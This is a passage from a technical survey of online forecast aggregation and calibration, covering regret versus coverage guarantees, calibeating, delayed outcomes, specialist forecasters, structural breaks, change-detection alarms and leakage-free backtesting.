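Lee and colleagues found that the method improved the forecasts in all their experiments, which covered several foundation models and standard datasets. A simple average of the two forecasts did poorly, so the learned weights were important. The experiments used point forecasts. The linear forecaster counts all past data equally, and only the fast weights discount older data. After a break that changes how the series depends on its recent values, the aggregator can quickly move weight to whichever forecast is better. If both are wrong in the same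 direction, however, the error persists until the linear forecaster relearns.

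## Low regret and calibration are different guarantees

Aggregators have bounds on regret, and correctors have bounds on average bias or coverage. A system can meet one kind of bound and badly fail the other, so a designer who needs both properties has to check which guarantee each component provides and over what period it holds.

### Low regret with a large bias

Angelopoulos and colleagues construct an example with squared error. Suppose the outcomes repeat the pattern −1, −1, −1, 3. The best constant forecast is their mean, 0, which has squared errors of 1, 1, 1 and 9, or 12 per cycle. A forecaster that knows the pattern can predict −1 three times without error, then predict 3 + √12 ≈ 6.464 in the fourth round, for a squared error of 12. Its regret is then zero at the end of every cycle, but its forecasts average (−3 + 6.464)/4 ≈ 0.866, while the outcomes average 0.

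Regret does not reveal the bias because the comparator is a constant, which cannot follow the pattern, so the forecaster's accuracy in three rounds offsets its error in the fourth. The same can happen on any series whose outcomes vary. If the outcomes have standard deviation s, a forecaster that always predicts the outcome plus s has a bias of s and an average squared error of s², the same as the best constant. For the series in the original example, s is 1.732. No forecaster with zero regret can have a bias larger than s, because the square of the average error never exceeds the average squared error. In the original example, a corrector that subtracts 0.866 from every forecast would remove the bias and lower the average squared error from 3 to 2.25.

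Coverage can also fail when regret is low. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (Liu, Dobriban and Orabona, 2026) gives an example in which every error has the same size S and the interval's half-width in round t is S + 1/√t. For a 90% coverage target, the pinball loss in round t is 0.1/√t higher than it would be with the best constant half-width, S. After 10,000 rounds the average excess loss is only about 0.002, and it keeps falling. But every interval contains its outcome, so coverage stays at 100% instead of approaching 90%.

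Forecasts can also have no bias on average and still have high regret. If the outcome is always 0 and the forecasts alternate between 1 and −1, the average bias goes to zero, but the squared error is 1 in every round, while always forecasting 0 would give no error. The badly tuned quantile tracker described earlier had the same problem. It reached its coverage target with a threshold that kept jumping far above the errors.

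Calibration in the stricter sense, where the event's frequency matches each stated probability separately, implies that no constant forecast could have had a lower Brier score, but another forecaster still could. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) gives an example in which it rains every other day. One forecaster says 100% before each wet day and 0% before each dry one, while another says 50% every day. Both are calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0 and 0.25. An aggregator that always copied the second forecaster would be calibrated and still have a regret of 0.25 per round against the first.

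### When low regret does give coverage

In *The Relationship between No-Regret Learning and Online Conformal Prediction*, Ramalingam, Kiyani and Roth (2025) prove that low regret implies coverage under two main conditions. The errors must be independent draws from one distribution, and the threshold must depend only on past rounds, not on context such as the current hour or weather. The argument has three steps.

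1. The expected pinball loss is lowest at the correct threshold and rises at least in proportion to the squared distance from it. Low regret therefore means that most thresholds were close to the correct one.
2. If the errors do not cluster at a few values, thresholds that are close together have similar coverage.
3. Each threshold is independent of the new error, so over many rounds the observed coverage is close to the expected coverage.

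For example, suppose the errors are uniform between 0 and 1 and the target is 90%. A threshold q then has an expected excess loss of (q − 0.9)²/2. If the average excess is 0.0002, the root-mean-square distance of q from 0.9 is 0.02, so expected coverage is within two percentage points of the target. Because this argument takes a square root, when total regret grows like √T, the bound on the coverage error shrinks only like T^(−1/4). The direct proof for a quantile tracker gives a bound that shrinks like 1/T.

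Low regret does not guarantee any coverage on adversarial sequences. Ramalingam and colleagues give an example with a 50% coverage target, in which the errors alternate between 0.5 and 1 and the thresholds between 0.4 and 0.9. Each threshold is 0.1 below the error, so no interval contains its outcome. Regret is still negative, because the thresholds have a pinball loss of 0.05 in every round and the best constant threshold has an average loss of 0.125.

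Context causes the same failure even with independent data. For example, a coin toss might decide whether the error is 0.5 or 1, and the forecaster might see the result before choosing between 0.4 and 0.9. Many correctors used in practice rely on context, for instance to widen intervals at hours when errors are usually large. For these correctors, a low pinball loss is not evidence of correct coverage, even when the data are independent.

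Swap regret is a stricter measure that avoids this problem. Its comparator applies a fixed replacement rule to the algorithm's own thresholds, such as "use 0.5 instead of 0.4, and 1 instead of 0.9". In the example, this rule would have had no loss, so the swap regret is 0.05 per round. Ramalingam and colleagues show that low swap regret is equivalent, up to some error terms, to threshold-calibrated coverage, meaning that coverage is close to the target among rounds with the same threshold.

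If swap regret is low, no other constant would have had much lower pinball loss than v in the rounds with threshold v. So v is close to the constant with the lowest loss, which is the target quantile of the errors in those rounds and covers the right share of them. Conversely, if v covers the right share, it must be close to that quantile, so replacing it would reduce the loss only slightly. Because this reasoning applies to each group of rounds in hindsight, it also works with adversarial sequences and with context.

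Low swap regret implies coverage near the target only if the errors in each group vary. In the alternating example, thresholds of 0.5 and 1 have zero swap regret but 100% coverage, because all the errors in a group are identical. The thresholds must also come from a limited grid, since a threshold that occurs only once forms a group of one round. With 1,000 rounds spread evenly over 100 thresholds, each group has ten rounds, and at a 90% target its coverage has a standard deviation of about nine percentage points from chance alone.

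Ordinary long-run coverage follows from a different measure, which Liu, Dobriban and Orabona call linearized regret:

Σ g_t (b_t − u)

Here b_t is the threshold, g_t is the slope of the pinball loss at b_t, and u is a constant comparator. As in quantile tracking, the slopes for hits and misses cancel only at the target coverage. If there are too many of either, the slopes have a large sum, and the linearized regret against some distant u is very large. An algorithm that limits linearized regret against every u must therefore have coverage close to its target. The half-width S + 1/√t doesn't meet this condition, because its linearized regret against any u below S grows in proportion to T.

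The gradient trick also limits linearized regret, but only against mixtures of the forecasters, so it does not guarantee coverage if all their prediction intervals are too narrow. Strongly adaptive correctors limit ordinary regret on every interval of time, but *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (2026) points out that such bounds do not directly imply coverage. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) instead changes the loss so that any algorithm whose average regret goes to zero reaches the coverage target.

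### Recalibrating a forecaster online

Foster and Hart's method, calibeating, removes a forecaster's calibration error while keeping its ability to tell different cases apart. It relies on splitting the Brier score into a sum of two parts, both based on grouping the rounds by the probability the forecaster stated. The calibration part is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the event's frequency in its group. The refinement part is the average variance of the outcomes within the groups.

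Suppose a forecaster always says 70% and the event occurs half the time. The Brier score is 0.5 × 0.3² + 0.5 × 0.7² = 0.29, which is the sum of a calibration part, (0.7 − 0.5)² = 0.04, and a refinement part, 0.25. Replacing every 70% with 50% would lower the score to 0.25, the lowest any replacement could achieve. In general, the refinement part is the lowest Brier score possible after giving each stated probability a new value. A calibrated forecaster's score already equals its refinement part. It therefore has no regret against constant forecasts, because a constant forecast gives every stated probability the same new value.

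A poorly calibrated forecaster can still be very informative. *Faster Recalibration of an Online Predictor via Approachability* (Okoroafor, Kleinberg and Sun, 2023) gives the example of a forecaster who says 80% before every wet day and 20% before every dry one. The forecaster's Brier score of 0.04 consists entirely of calibration error, so recalibration could reduce it to zero. Good calibration, however, is weak evidence of skill. Foster and Vohra proved in 1998 that randomised forecasts can be well calibrated on any sequence without any knowledge of the weather.

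The best replacement values are known only in hindsight. Online, calibeating replaces each forecast with the event's frequency in earlier rounds that had the same forecast. If it rained on 12 of the 25 days with a 70% forecast so far, the next 70% becomes 48%. After t rounds with m different forecast values, the average Brier score is at most the original forecaster's refinement part plus

m (ln(t/m) + 1) / t

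This holds for every sequence of forecasts and outcomes. The proof uses an identity for the outcomes y_1, …, y_n in one group, where ȳ_i is the average of the first i:

Σ (y_i − ȳ_n)² = Σ (1 − 1/i) (y_i − ȳ_{i−1})²

The left side is the loss from forecasting with the final average, which is known only in hindsight. Without the factor (1 − 1/i), the right side would be the loss from forecasting with the running average. The running average's loss is therefore higher by at most 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, which is no more than ln n + 1. Adding these differences over all the groups gives the bound.

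If the forecaster uses 11 values (0%, 10% and so on), the bound on the extra loss takes about 1,650 rounds to fall below 0.04, the saving in the 70% example. Foster and Hart also give a version that adds one imaginary outcome of 1/2 to each group's average. Its bound is a quarter as large and falls below 0.04 after about 300 rounds. They prove that no method can guarantee an extra loss that shrinks faster than (ln t)/t.

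These results are for the Brier score. Foster and Hart (2026), in *Proper Calibeating*, show that the running average also works for every proper score that changes smoothly enough with the forecast. Calibration carries over to all bounded proper scores. They prove that it is equivalent to no regret for every user with bounded gains and losses who acts on the forecasts as stated. If the forecasts are calibrated, for example, a road service that grits whenever the chance of frost exceeds 30% could not have gained by treating all the 40% forecasts as 20%.

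For a continuous outcome, the same split applies to the Brier score at each threshold in the CRPS. The recalibrated probabilities may need sorting to form a valid distribution, as with quantiles learned separately at each level.

### Recalibrating several forecasters

With several forecasters, the goal is multi-calibeating, which means matching the lowest refinement part among them. *Calibeating Made Simple* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) recalibrates each forecaster separately and then combines the results with an aggregator. The proof adds together two bounds. The aggregator's loss exceeds that of the best recalibrated forecaster by at most the aggregator's regret, and that forecaster's loss exceeds its refinement part by at most the extra loss from recalibration.

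For N forecasters with m values each, the total excess over T rounds is of order

- ln N + m ln T for mixable losses such as the Brier and log scores, and
- √(T ln N) + √(mKT) for bounded proper scores in general, where K is the number of possible outcomes.

Chen and colleagues prove lower bounds of essentially the same order, so no algorithm can improve these worst-case rates by more than a constant factor.

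If three forecasters of a yes-or-no event each use 11 forecast values, the aggregating algorithm and the second version of calibeating together have an excess Brier loss of at most (ln 3)/2 + 11 (ln(1000/11) + 1)/4 = 15.7 over 1,000 rounds, or 0.016 per round. Almost all of this bound comes from recalibration, so rounding the forecasts to fewer values tightens it more than dropping a forecaster does, although rounding can discard information.

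Foster and Hart's simplest method for several forecasters instead groups the rounds by the combination of forecasts. Three forecasters with 11 values each have 1,331 combinations, more than the number of rounds. But the combinations contain information that separate recalibration cannot use. In the earlier example, the two rain forecasters with independent signals are already calibrated, so recalibrating them separately changes nothing, and matching the better one gives a Brier score of 0.21. A method that groups by combination learns that the chance of rain is 84% when both forecast 70%, and its score approaches 0.181. This method is worth testing when there are two forecasters and few values.

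The combined forecast also needs its own calibration check, because pooling calibrated forecasts generally produces an underconfident one. Chen and colleagues give a randomised algorithm for yes-or-no events that keeps the ln N + m ln T regret rate under the Brier score. The calibration part of the algorithm's score also shrinks like 1/√T, up to logarithmic factors, so the average gap between its stated probabilities and the observed frequencies shrinks roughly like T^(−1/4).

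Okoroafor and colleagues had found a trade-off between such gaps and average regret relative to the original forecaster. Their method can reduce both at a rate of T^(−1/3), or it can reduce regret faster, at T^(−2/5), while reducing the gaps more slowly, at T^(−1/5). For the Brier score and a small set of forecast values, Chen and colleagues' algorithm improves on the second option for both regret and the gaps.

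### Errors that cancel across a shift

All these calibration guarantees cover the record as a whole. Suppose a forecaster says 70% in each of 2,000 rounds, and the event occurs 90% of the time in the first half and 50% in the second. Over the whole record it occurs 70% of the time, so the forecaster looks perfectly calibrated even though the forecasts are 20 percentage points off in each half.

Calibeating does not solve this problem, because its benchmark also averages outcomes over the whole record for each forecast value. For the 70% forecasts, that average is 70%, so the benchmark equals the original forecaster's Brier score and calibeating guarantees no improvement. The table shows expected Brier scores for several ways of replacing the 70% forecasts.

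| Forecast | First half | Second half | Whole record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 70% | 0.130 | 0.290 | 0.210 |
| Average of all past outcomes | 0.091 | 0.330 | 0.210 |
| Recent outcomes weighted more (step 0.05) | 0.093 | 0.258 | 0.175 |
| True frequency in each half | 0.090 | 0.250 | 0.170 |

In the second half, recalibrating with all past outcomes is worse than not recalibrating. The true frequency is 50% after the shift, but the running average is about 90% when the shift occurs and falls only to 70% by the end. The loss from recalibrating in the second half almost exactly cancels the gain in the first.

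The third row uses the running bias term from earlier, with a separate correction for each forecast value. After each outcome, the new forecast is 95% of the old one plus 5% of the outcome, with outcomes coded as 0 or 1. This removes most of the avoidable loss and provides a guarantee for shorter periods. The earlier formula for average bias also holds when counting starts in a later round. The recalibrated forecast lies between 0 and 1, so the correction can change by at most 1. Over any 1,000 consecutive uses of the 70% forecast, the average bias is therefore at most 1/(0.05 × 1,000) = 0.02, or two percentage points.

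Chen and colleagues' proof method also gives a stronger result. They run a separate copy of a low-regret algorithm for each forecast value, and the running average is only one algorithm that works. An algorithm with low regret on every interval, such as Follow-the-Leading-History, would extend the refinement benchmark to every stretch of time, because the time steps in a stretch that share a forecast value are consecutive in the sequence that value's copy sees.

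Guarantees designed for a changing series can still let errors cancel. In *Adaptive Calibration in Non-Stationary Environments*, Liu, Luo and Ratliff (2026) consider a series of T rounds divided into W stretches, each with a constant event probability. Their algorithm doesn't need to know W, and its total calibration error is of order √(WT), apart from logarithms. Classical algorithms for arbitrary sequences guarantee an error of order T^(2/3), and *Efficient Sequential Calibration with O(T^(2/3−ε)) Error Bound* (2026) lowers that exponent slightly. With two stretches and 10,000 rounds, √(WT) is 141 and T^(2/3) is 464. But the error measure still compares each stated probability with a single frequency for the whole record, so it would give the forecaster who always says 70% an error of zero.

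A designer can also ask for calibration within chosen groups of rounds. Lee, Noarov and colleagues (2022), in *Online Minimax Multiobjective Optimization*, give an algorithm that is calibrated and calibeats every forecaster within each group at once. Ramalingam and colleagues allow a group to be defined by anything known at the start of the round, such as the calendar month. However, the general bound on total error from Lee, Noarov and colleagues grows like √T, where T is the length of the whole series, so it is of little use for a short month in a long record.

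### Which windows to check

A calibration check needs a window short enough to fall within one regime and long enough to average out chance. If the true probability is 70%, the observed frequency over n forecasts has a standard deviation of 0.46/√n. An error of 20 percentage points equals three standard deviations after 48 forecasts, an error of 10 points after 189, and an error of 5 points after 756. If one forecast in ten is 70%, detecting a 20-point error in those forecasts takes about 480 rounds.

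The position of the window also matters. A window centred on the break in the two-halves example would again show a frequency of 70%. If windows of length L start every L/2 rounds, any regime of at least 1.5L rounds contains a complete window. If the windows do not overlap, a regime may need to last nearly 2L rounds to contain one. Since the length of the next regime is unknown, it makes sense to check two or three window lengths.

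Short windows contain too few forecasts to examine every forecast value separately. The average signed error over all forecasts is less noisy, but errors at different values can cancel. If the event occurs 70% of the time after an 80% forecast and 30% of the time after a 20% forecast, and both forecasts are equally common, the average signed error is zero even though the forecaster is overconfident. Checking forecasts above and below 50% separately would reveal this. The equivalent for interval forecasts is to calculate coverage separately for wide and narrow intervals in each window, and to count misses above and below the interval.

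Chance alone makes the calibration part of the Brier score positive, which matters in short windows. With 100 rounds spread over ten forecast values from 5% to 95%, a perfectly calibrated forecaster has an expected calibration part of about 0.017. That is a large fraction of the 0.04 that a real 20-point error produces, so measured values are best compared with 0.017 rather than zero.

More checks also produce more false alarms. Twenty windows with ten forecast values each give 200 checks. A calibrated forecaster would exceed two standard deviations in about nine of them, and would exceed three standard deviations at least once in about half of such records. If someone looks at a growing record after every round, ordinary confidence limits are too narrow. *Distribution-free binary classification* (2020) uses slightly wider limits that hold at all sample sizes at once.

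When regimes are observable, grouping rounds by regime is better than grouping them by date alone. *Grid-Oriented Probabilistic Load Forecasting for AI Data Centers* (2026) adjusts each predicted quantile using errors from the previous 14 days that occurred under the same type of workload. If there are fewer than 200 of these, it uses all the errors from those 14 days. It reports the coverage of its 90% intervals both overall and for each type of workload, which shows whether too many misses in one type are being offset by too few in another.

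Regret must be measured over the same windows. The forecaster who always says 70% has zero regret against every constant over the whole record, but within each half its regret against the best constant is 0.04 per round. A windowed regret check would therefore also have found the problem. It would have missed the bias in the repeating pattern of −1, −1, −1 and 3, because regret is zero in every complete cycle and only the signed errors show the bias.

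## Delayed outcomes, missing forecasters and fair tests

The regret bounds require every forecaster to report in every round and every outcome to arrive before the next forecast is due. Many real systems don't meet these conditions, and statistical offices sometimes revise figures that an aggregator has already used.

### Late outcomes and aggregators

If each forecast is made h rounds ahead, the outcomes of D = h − 1 earlier forecasts are still unknown when the next one is due. This delays the response to a break, because the forecasts for the next h − 1 rounds have already been issued and new weights can help only from the h-th round on.

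One remedy runs h copies of the aggregator in rotation. With h = 3, the first copy handles days 1, 4, 7 and so on, and always learns its last outcome before its next turn. Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, extended this idea to delays that vary. Their algorithm gives each round to any copy that is not waiting for an outcome, and starts a new copy if all of them are waiting. If the ordinary algorithm's regret after n rounds is at most f(n), the regret with a constant delay is at most

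(D + 1) × f(n / (D + 1))

The proof adds up the copies' regrets. The sum is at least as large as the true regret, because each copy's regret is measured against its own best comparator.

If f grows like √n, the delay multiplies the bound by √(D + 1). For a mixable loss, f is constant and the factor is D + 1. With the three temperature forecasters from earlier, the bound rises from 27.5 to 82.4 degrees for forecasts three days ahead. Each copy also learns from only a third of the data, so if one forecaster's CRPS is half a degree lower than another's, its weight relative to the other's takes about 104 days to double instead of 35.

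In the worst case, no algorithm can avoid this kind of penalty. An adversary can hold the losses constant for D + 1 rounds at a time, so a series of n rounds contains only n/(D + 1) separate pieces of evidence. But Joulani and colleagues show that when outcomes are independent and come from one distribution, delay only adds a term proportional to the largest number of outstanding outcomes. Delay therefore does little harm on a long, stable series and much more on one that keeps changing.

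Rotation works badly when the record is short. With 26 forecasts a year and three copies, each copy gets only about nine outcomes a year. *Online Learning with Optimism and Delay* (Flaspohler, Orabona and colleagues, 2021) instead uses a single aggregator that learns from every known loss and adds a guess, called a hint, for the missing ones. Good hints reduce the regret, which stays within the order of √((D + 1)T) even if the hints are bad. The paper's experiments used the newest known slope of the loss as the guess for each missing slope. With two outcomes outstanding, that slope counts four times, once for its own round, once for each of the two missing rounds and once for the coming round.

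Their most successful algorithm, DORM+, has no learning rate to tune. It keeps a running total of how much each forecaster has outperformed the aggregator, and resets the total to zero whenever it would become negative. A forecaster that did badly for years can therefore regain weight without first making up its old losses.

Flaspohler and colleagues combined six models that forecast rain and temperature in the western United States several weeks ahead. When they made each forecast, two or three earlier outcomes were still unknown. The table shows root mean squared errors for 2011–2020. The best single model is the one that, in hindsight, had the lowest error over the ten years.

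| Task | Best single model | DORM+ | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain, weeks 3–4 | 21.973 | 21.675 | −1.4% |
| Rain, weeks 5–6 | 21.993 | 21.838 | −0.7% |
| Temperature, weeks 3–4 | 2.253 | 2.247 | −0.3% |
| Temperature, weeks 5–6 | 2.270 | 2.303 | +1.5% |

The gains were small, but DORM+ avoided the worst models, whose errors were 6% to 13% higher than the best model's. Another version set its learning rate from a loose upper bound on its regret. Its weights stayed almost equal, and it did worse than the year's best model. With so few rounds, a learning rate that is safe in the worst case may be too low to change the weights much.

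### Late errors and correctors

*Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (El Halabi and Brandt, 2026) studies a corrector that sets its working level for round t + h using its level in round t and whether that round was a hit or a miss. This is equivalent to running h correctors in rotation, so the bound on the long-run coverage error is h times as large. With a step of 0.05, a starting level of 0.1 and 500 rounds, the bound rises from 3.8 percentage points for forecasts one step ahead to 26.6 for forecasts seven steps ahead.

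A single level that moves after every new outcome has a better bound. When the level falls below zero, new intervals are infinite, and only the h − 1 intervals already issued can still miss. The level therefore stays between −hγ and 1 + hγ, where γ is the step size, and adding up the updates gives

|average miss rate − α| ≤ (max(α_1, 1 − α_1) + hγ) / (γT)

In the same example, this is 5 percentage points. The drawback is overshooting, since up to h misses can push the level down before the outcome for the first wider interval arrives. With h = 24 and γ = 0.05, these misses could lower the level by more than 1, so long horizons need a smaller step size. The rotating version does not overshoot in this way, and El Halabi and Brandt's analysis supports a larger step size for it at longer horizons, because the ideal level moves further between a forecast and its outcome.

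Whether late errors are still useful depends on how long the pattern in them lasts. If neighbouring errors have correlation φ and the correlation fades geometrically, its time scale is L = −1/ln φ. For φ = 0.95, L is 19.5 rounds, and the correlation is 0.60 between errors 10 rounds apart but only 0.13 between errors 40 rounds apart. In simulations, the ratio h/L explained interval quality well for this kind of error, but less well when volatility clustered or regimes switched at random. For volatile series, the ratio was a better guide to whether dividing errors by current volatility would help. This scaling makes sense only if the volatility is likely to last until the target date.

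### Bias at several horizons

A model can be unbiased an hour ahead and badly biased a day ahead. The sign is a horizon at which most misses fall on the same side of the interval. Adaptive conformal inference restores coverage by widening the interval on both sides, although moving it would be enough. Lade, Sai Krishna J. and Kumar (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Adaptive Conformal Inference for Multi-Horizon Time Series Forecasting*, add a bias correction with separate settings for each horizon:

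1. When an outcome arrives, compute the signed error of the forecast made h steps earlier, and set the bias estimate to 95% of its old value plus 5% of this error.
2. Ignore the estimate unless it exceeds half the median absolute deviation of recent errors.
3. Otherwise, subtract it from the stored errors, add it to the forecast, and compute the interval from the corrected errors.
4. Adjust the working level after each miss or hit, as usual.

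In one example, a regression model was left unchanged after the series jumped by 5, and its errors then averaged 3.99. The corrected intervals had a mean width of 5.50, compared with 8.67 for the ordinary method, with the same coverage. Using the true bias would have given a width of 3.43.

The benefit depended on the model. When the mean and the volatility changed together, the correction lowered the interval score by 32% for the regression but raised it by 0.5% for a random-walk model, which adjusts to a new level by itself. On three real datasets with no artificial shifts, the correction made the scores 6%, 8% and 15% worse.

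Autocorrelated errors may explain the poor results on real data. Lade and colleagues calculate that the method would correct an unbiased forecast only about 3.5% of the time, but they assume independent errors. If neighbouring errors have a correlation of 0.8, the bias estimate is 2.7 times as noisy, and the rate of false corrections rises to about 44%. Such correlation is normal at long horizons, because two 24-hour-ahead forecasts made an hour apart share 23 hours of unforeseen events. A designer should therefore raise the threshold to match the autocorrelation and check that the correction helps at each horizon.

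### Forecasters that drop out or specialise

Adding nothing to a forecaster's total loss for the rounds it misses raises its weight relative to the others. With a learning rate of 0.04 and a typical CRPS of 1 degree, a 100-day absence would multiply that relative weight by about 55. A much larger weight after an outage is a sign of this problem.

The sleeping-experts approach instead charges an absent forecaster the aggregator's own loss. V'yugin and Trunov generalise this with a confidence level p_k between 0 and 1, which must be set before the outcome arrives. At p_k = 1 the forecast counts in full, and at p_k = 0 the forecaster is asleep. The aggregator combines the forecasts using the weights

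p_k w_k / Σ_j p_j w_j

and then multiplies each stored weight w_k by

exp(−η [p_k ℓ_k + (1 − p_k) ℓ])

where ℓ_k is the forecaster's loss and ℓ is the aggregator's. Suppose three forecasters have stored weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first drops out. The other two get weights of 0.6 and 0.4 in the combination. If they lose 1 and 2 while the combination loses 1.3, a learning rate of 0.1 gives new stored weights of 0.502, 0.310 and 0.187. The absent forecaster keeps almost the same weight.

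The method treats a forecaster with confidence p_k as if it had copied the aggregator's forecast for the remaining share, 1 − p_k. The aggregator's forecast then depends on itself, but its own terms cancel from the mixability condition, leaving the ordinary condition with weights p_k w_k / Σ_j p_j w_j. The CRPS satisfies this condition, as explained earlier. For every forecaster, the sum of p_k(ℓ − ℓ_k) over all rounds is therefore at most (ln N)/η. This bound compares the aggregator with each forecaster mainly in the rounds where that forecaster is confident.

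V'yugin and Trunov tested the method on hourly electricity demand, with about five years of data for training and one for testing. They built 21 forecasters: one for all conditions, one for each season, and one for each combination of a season and a six-hour part of the day. Each modelled how demand depends on temperature. A forecaster's confidence was 1 within its period and then fell steadily to zero, over two hours for parts of the day and half a season for seasons.

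Combining the forecasters with these gradual confidence levels gave lower losses than treating all 21 as always competent, using the all-conditions forecaster alone, or switching specialists fully on or off. But the specialists' periods did not overlap in the on-off version, so the experiment doesn't show whether the gradual change or the overlap helped.

### Very large losses and revised data

At a learning rate of 0.04, a single data error that causes a CRPS of 500 degrees multiplies a forecaster's weight by about 2 × 10⁻⁹. Fixed share lets the forecaster recover. Another safeguard is to cap the loss used in the weight update while reporting uncapped losses in the test. Bernstein online aggregation and Flaspohler and colleagues' AdaHedgeD need no limit on the losses in advance. V'yugin and Trunov address the problem in *Online aggregation of unbounded losses using shifting experts with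 confidence*.

A backtest that uses today's version of a revised economic series gives the aggregator figures that nobody had at the time. The remedy is to store every version with its release date and to decide in advance whether the target is the first release or a later one. Plain exponential weights are easy to correct after a revision. If the new figure raises a forecaster's loss from 1.0 to 1.4 and the learning rate is 0.1, multiplying that forecaster's weight by exp(−0.04) and rescaling gives exactly the weights that the revised figure would have produced. With fixed share, the aggregator has to rerun the rounds from the revised one onward.

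### Breaks announced in advance

Some breaks have known dates, such as a change in market rules. *Announced Breaks Separate Conformal Reliability from Frequency Calibration* (Li, 2026) gives the example of Australia's electricity market, which began settling trades every five minutes in October 2021. Intervals calibrated at 90% before the change and then left unchanged covered only 51.5% of the next 400 days.

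The best way to restart a corrector depends on the aim. A trader needs the next interval to have a 90% chance of covering the outcome. Li therefore discards all errors from before the break and uses the 90% quantile of the errors since then. If these are independent, the expected gap between the interval's coverage and 90% shrinks like 1/√n after n rounds, which is the best possible order. An auditor who checks a finished quarter needs its average miss rate to be close to 10%. If adaptive conformal inference is restarted at the break, the gap between the average miss rate and 10% shrinks faster, like 1/n, provided that errors are bounded and any minimum width adds only a limited amount in total. However, an average miss rate close to 10% does not guarantee that the next interval has a 90% chance of covering the outcome.

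In simulations where the mean jumped by five standard deviations, the restarted quantile's coverage at the 50th forecast was on average 3.5 percentage points from 90%. The best of five methods that did not know when the jump happened was 5.2 points away. When there was no break, restarting did worse than DtACI, with a gap of 3.6 points compared with 1.7.

Most real breaks were too small for knowing their date to help. After each of 38 US interest-rate decisions, the restarted quantile was 12.8 points from its target on the tenth day, while DtACI was 6.8 points away. Of nine announced breaks in power markets and at a central bank, only the Australian one was large enough for restarting adaptive conformal inference to give a detectable gain. Even there, every method's interval at the 50th forecast missed 90% coverage by at least 45 points over the following days. Evidently, the first errors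 after the break did not predict later ones well.

An aggregator can use the known date of a possible change without discarding the forecasters' past record. For example, fixed share can redistribute half of all weight equally in that one round. With three forecasters, switching to a new leader then adds ln 6 ≈ 1.8 to the bound, instead of ln 600 ≈ 6.4 with the usual share of 0.5%. If the old leader remains the best, the round adds ln 2 ≈ 0.7. All three terms are divided by the learning rate.

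### Alarms for unannounced breaks

Since most breaks have no announced date, a designer may add a monitor that raises an alarm when errors change. One kind of monitor bets against exchangeability. It starts with wealth of 1 and gains when new errors look unusual compared with old ones. If the errors are exchangeable, the probability that its wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 5%.

*The Premise Is the Problem* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that long horizons break this guarantee. Forecasts of the next 96 values, issued one step apart, share 95 target values, so their errors are strongly correlated even when the series doesn't change. In simulations without any change, the monitor reached the alarm level in 2 or 3 of 60 runs when every forecast had fresh noise, and in 58 or 59 of 60 when the targets overlapped.

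Using only every 96th forecast restores the guarantee in this simplified setting, where the scoring rule is fixed and correct. On real data, it reduced the share of alarms from about 65% to about 4%. Part of that reduction may be because the monitor has fewer errors to work with, which also makes it slower to detect real changes.

A monitor can also fail because the corrector hides the change. Han and colleagues added a lasting artificial change to five real series and used a Kalman filter to correct the forecasts of three models. Within 960 steps, a monitor of the original models' errors raised an alarm in 28 of the 45 runs with the change and in none of the 45 without it. A monitor of the corrected forecasts' errors never raised an alarm. Monitoring the uncorrected forecasts is therefore better.

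The response to an alarm also needs testing. When the filter received outcomes immediately, the full response, which included resetting the filter's uncertainty, made errors grow out of control in 60 of 450 runs. Without the reset, this happened in one run. With realistic delays, it happened in 2 runs with the reset and 3 without, so the reset's effect depended strongly on when outcomes arrived.

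### Keeping future outcomes out of the test

The same overlap can make an adaptive method look much better than it is. Suppose a test scores a 96-step forecast as soon as it is issued and updates the method with all 96 outcomes. The method then receives 95 of the 96 values that its next forecast must predict. Han and colleagues found that a correction using the neighbouring forecast's outcomes could remove 84% to 95% of the error on four of the five series. The summaries of past errors they tested, which used only information available at the time, removed at most 23%.

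Their Kalman filter shows how misleading results with immediate outcomes can be. With immediate outcomes, it improved the forecasts in 12 of 15 combinations of a model and a series. When each value arrived only at its own time, it made the forecasts worse in 14, and the median squared error rose by 34%. When it had to wait for all 96 values, it made them worse in all 15, with a median rise of 60%. Another method, ORCA, improved the forecasts in all 12 combinations outside the weather series, so adaptation does not always fail.

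Several published methods received outcomes immediately, before they would be available in practice, a protocol that Lau and colleagues criticised in 2025. *Unmix Drift* (2026) states that updates may use only information available at the current time. It describes Lau and colleagues' alternative, in which a fast component learns from differences between successive forecasts and a slow one learns from complete outcomes once they arrive. *Act Now* (2024) warns that without these leaked outcomes there may be too little recent evidence, and online updates can then make forecasts worse.

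A simple check for leaks of this kind is to replace every value after time t with random numbers and rerun the system. All forecasts issued up to time t should stay exactly the same.

This check cannot find leaks from pretraining. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) compares versions of the forecasting model Moirai with and without test data in their training sets. Exposure to the test data lowered the largest version's average percentage error by 34 points. *fev-bench* (2025) describes two ways to prevent such leaks: keeping the test data secret, or collecting forecasts before the outcomes exist. Secret data makes it harder to see where a model fails, and waiting for outcomes can take months.

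### Tuning, coverage and comparisons

Every setting, including learning rates, shares, window lengths and the choice of forecasters, should be chosen using only data from before the test period. On V'yugin and Trunov's synthetic series, for example, the aggregating algorithm's relative loss was 0.542 with a share of 0.1% and 0.508 with a share of 1%. Choosing the better share after seeing the results would have made the method look 6% better, a larger gap than many of those between methods in earlier sections.

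An evaluation should report local coverage as well as average coverage. El Halabi and Brandt measure it by the largest gap between the miss rate and its target in any window of 100 or 250 rounds. Chance alone lowers coverage in the worst window, especially when windows are short. In 7,000 independent rounds with 90% intervals, coverage in the worst 100-round window is typically about 80%. A fair test therefore compares a forecaster's worst window with that of a simulated perfect forecaster, and includes a plot of rolling coverage to show when the failures occur.

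Averages across series can hide failures too. In *Dynamic Regime-Aware Conformal Calibration for Reliable Economic Forecast Intervals*, Oancea (2026) tested seven methods on 48 economic and financial series. A strongly adaptive method had the narrowest intervals, but its coverage was below 80% on five series and 75% on the worst. Oancea's own method had wider intervals, with coverage of at least 80.7% on every series. Oancea recommends the interval score because it penalises both width and misses, but also reports coverage because a good average score can hide poor coverage on some series.

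Finally, a comparison needs a measure of uncertainty that allows for correlated rounds. A block bootstrap does this in three steps.

1. Compute the difference between the two methods' losses in every round.
2. Draw blocks of consecutive differences at random, with replacement, until they form a series as long as the original, and record the mean.
3. Repeat this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the means is an approximate 95% interval for the difference.

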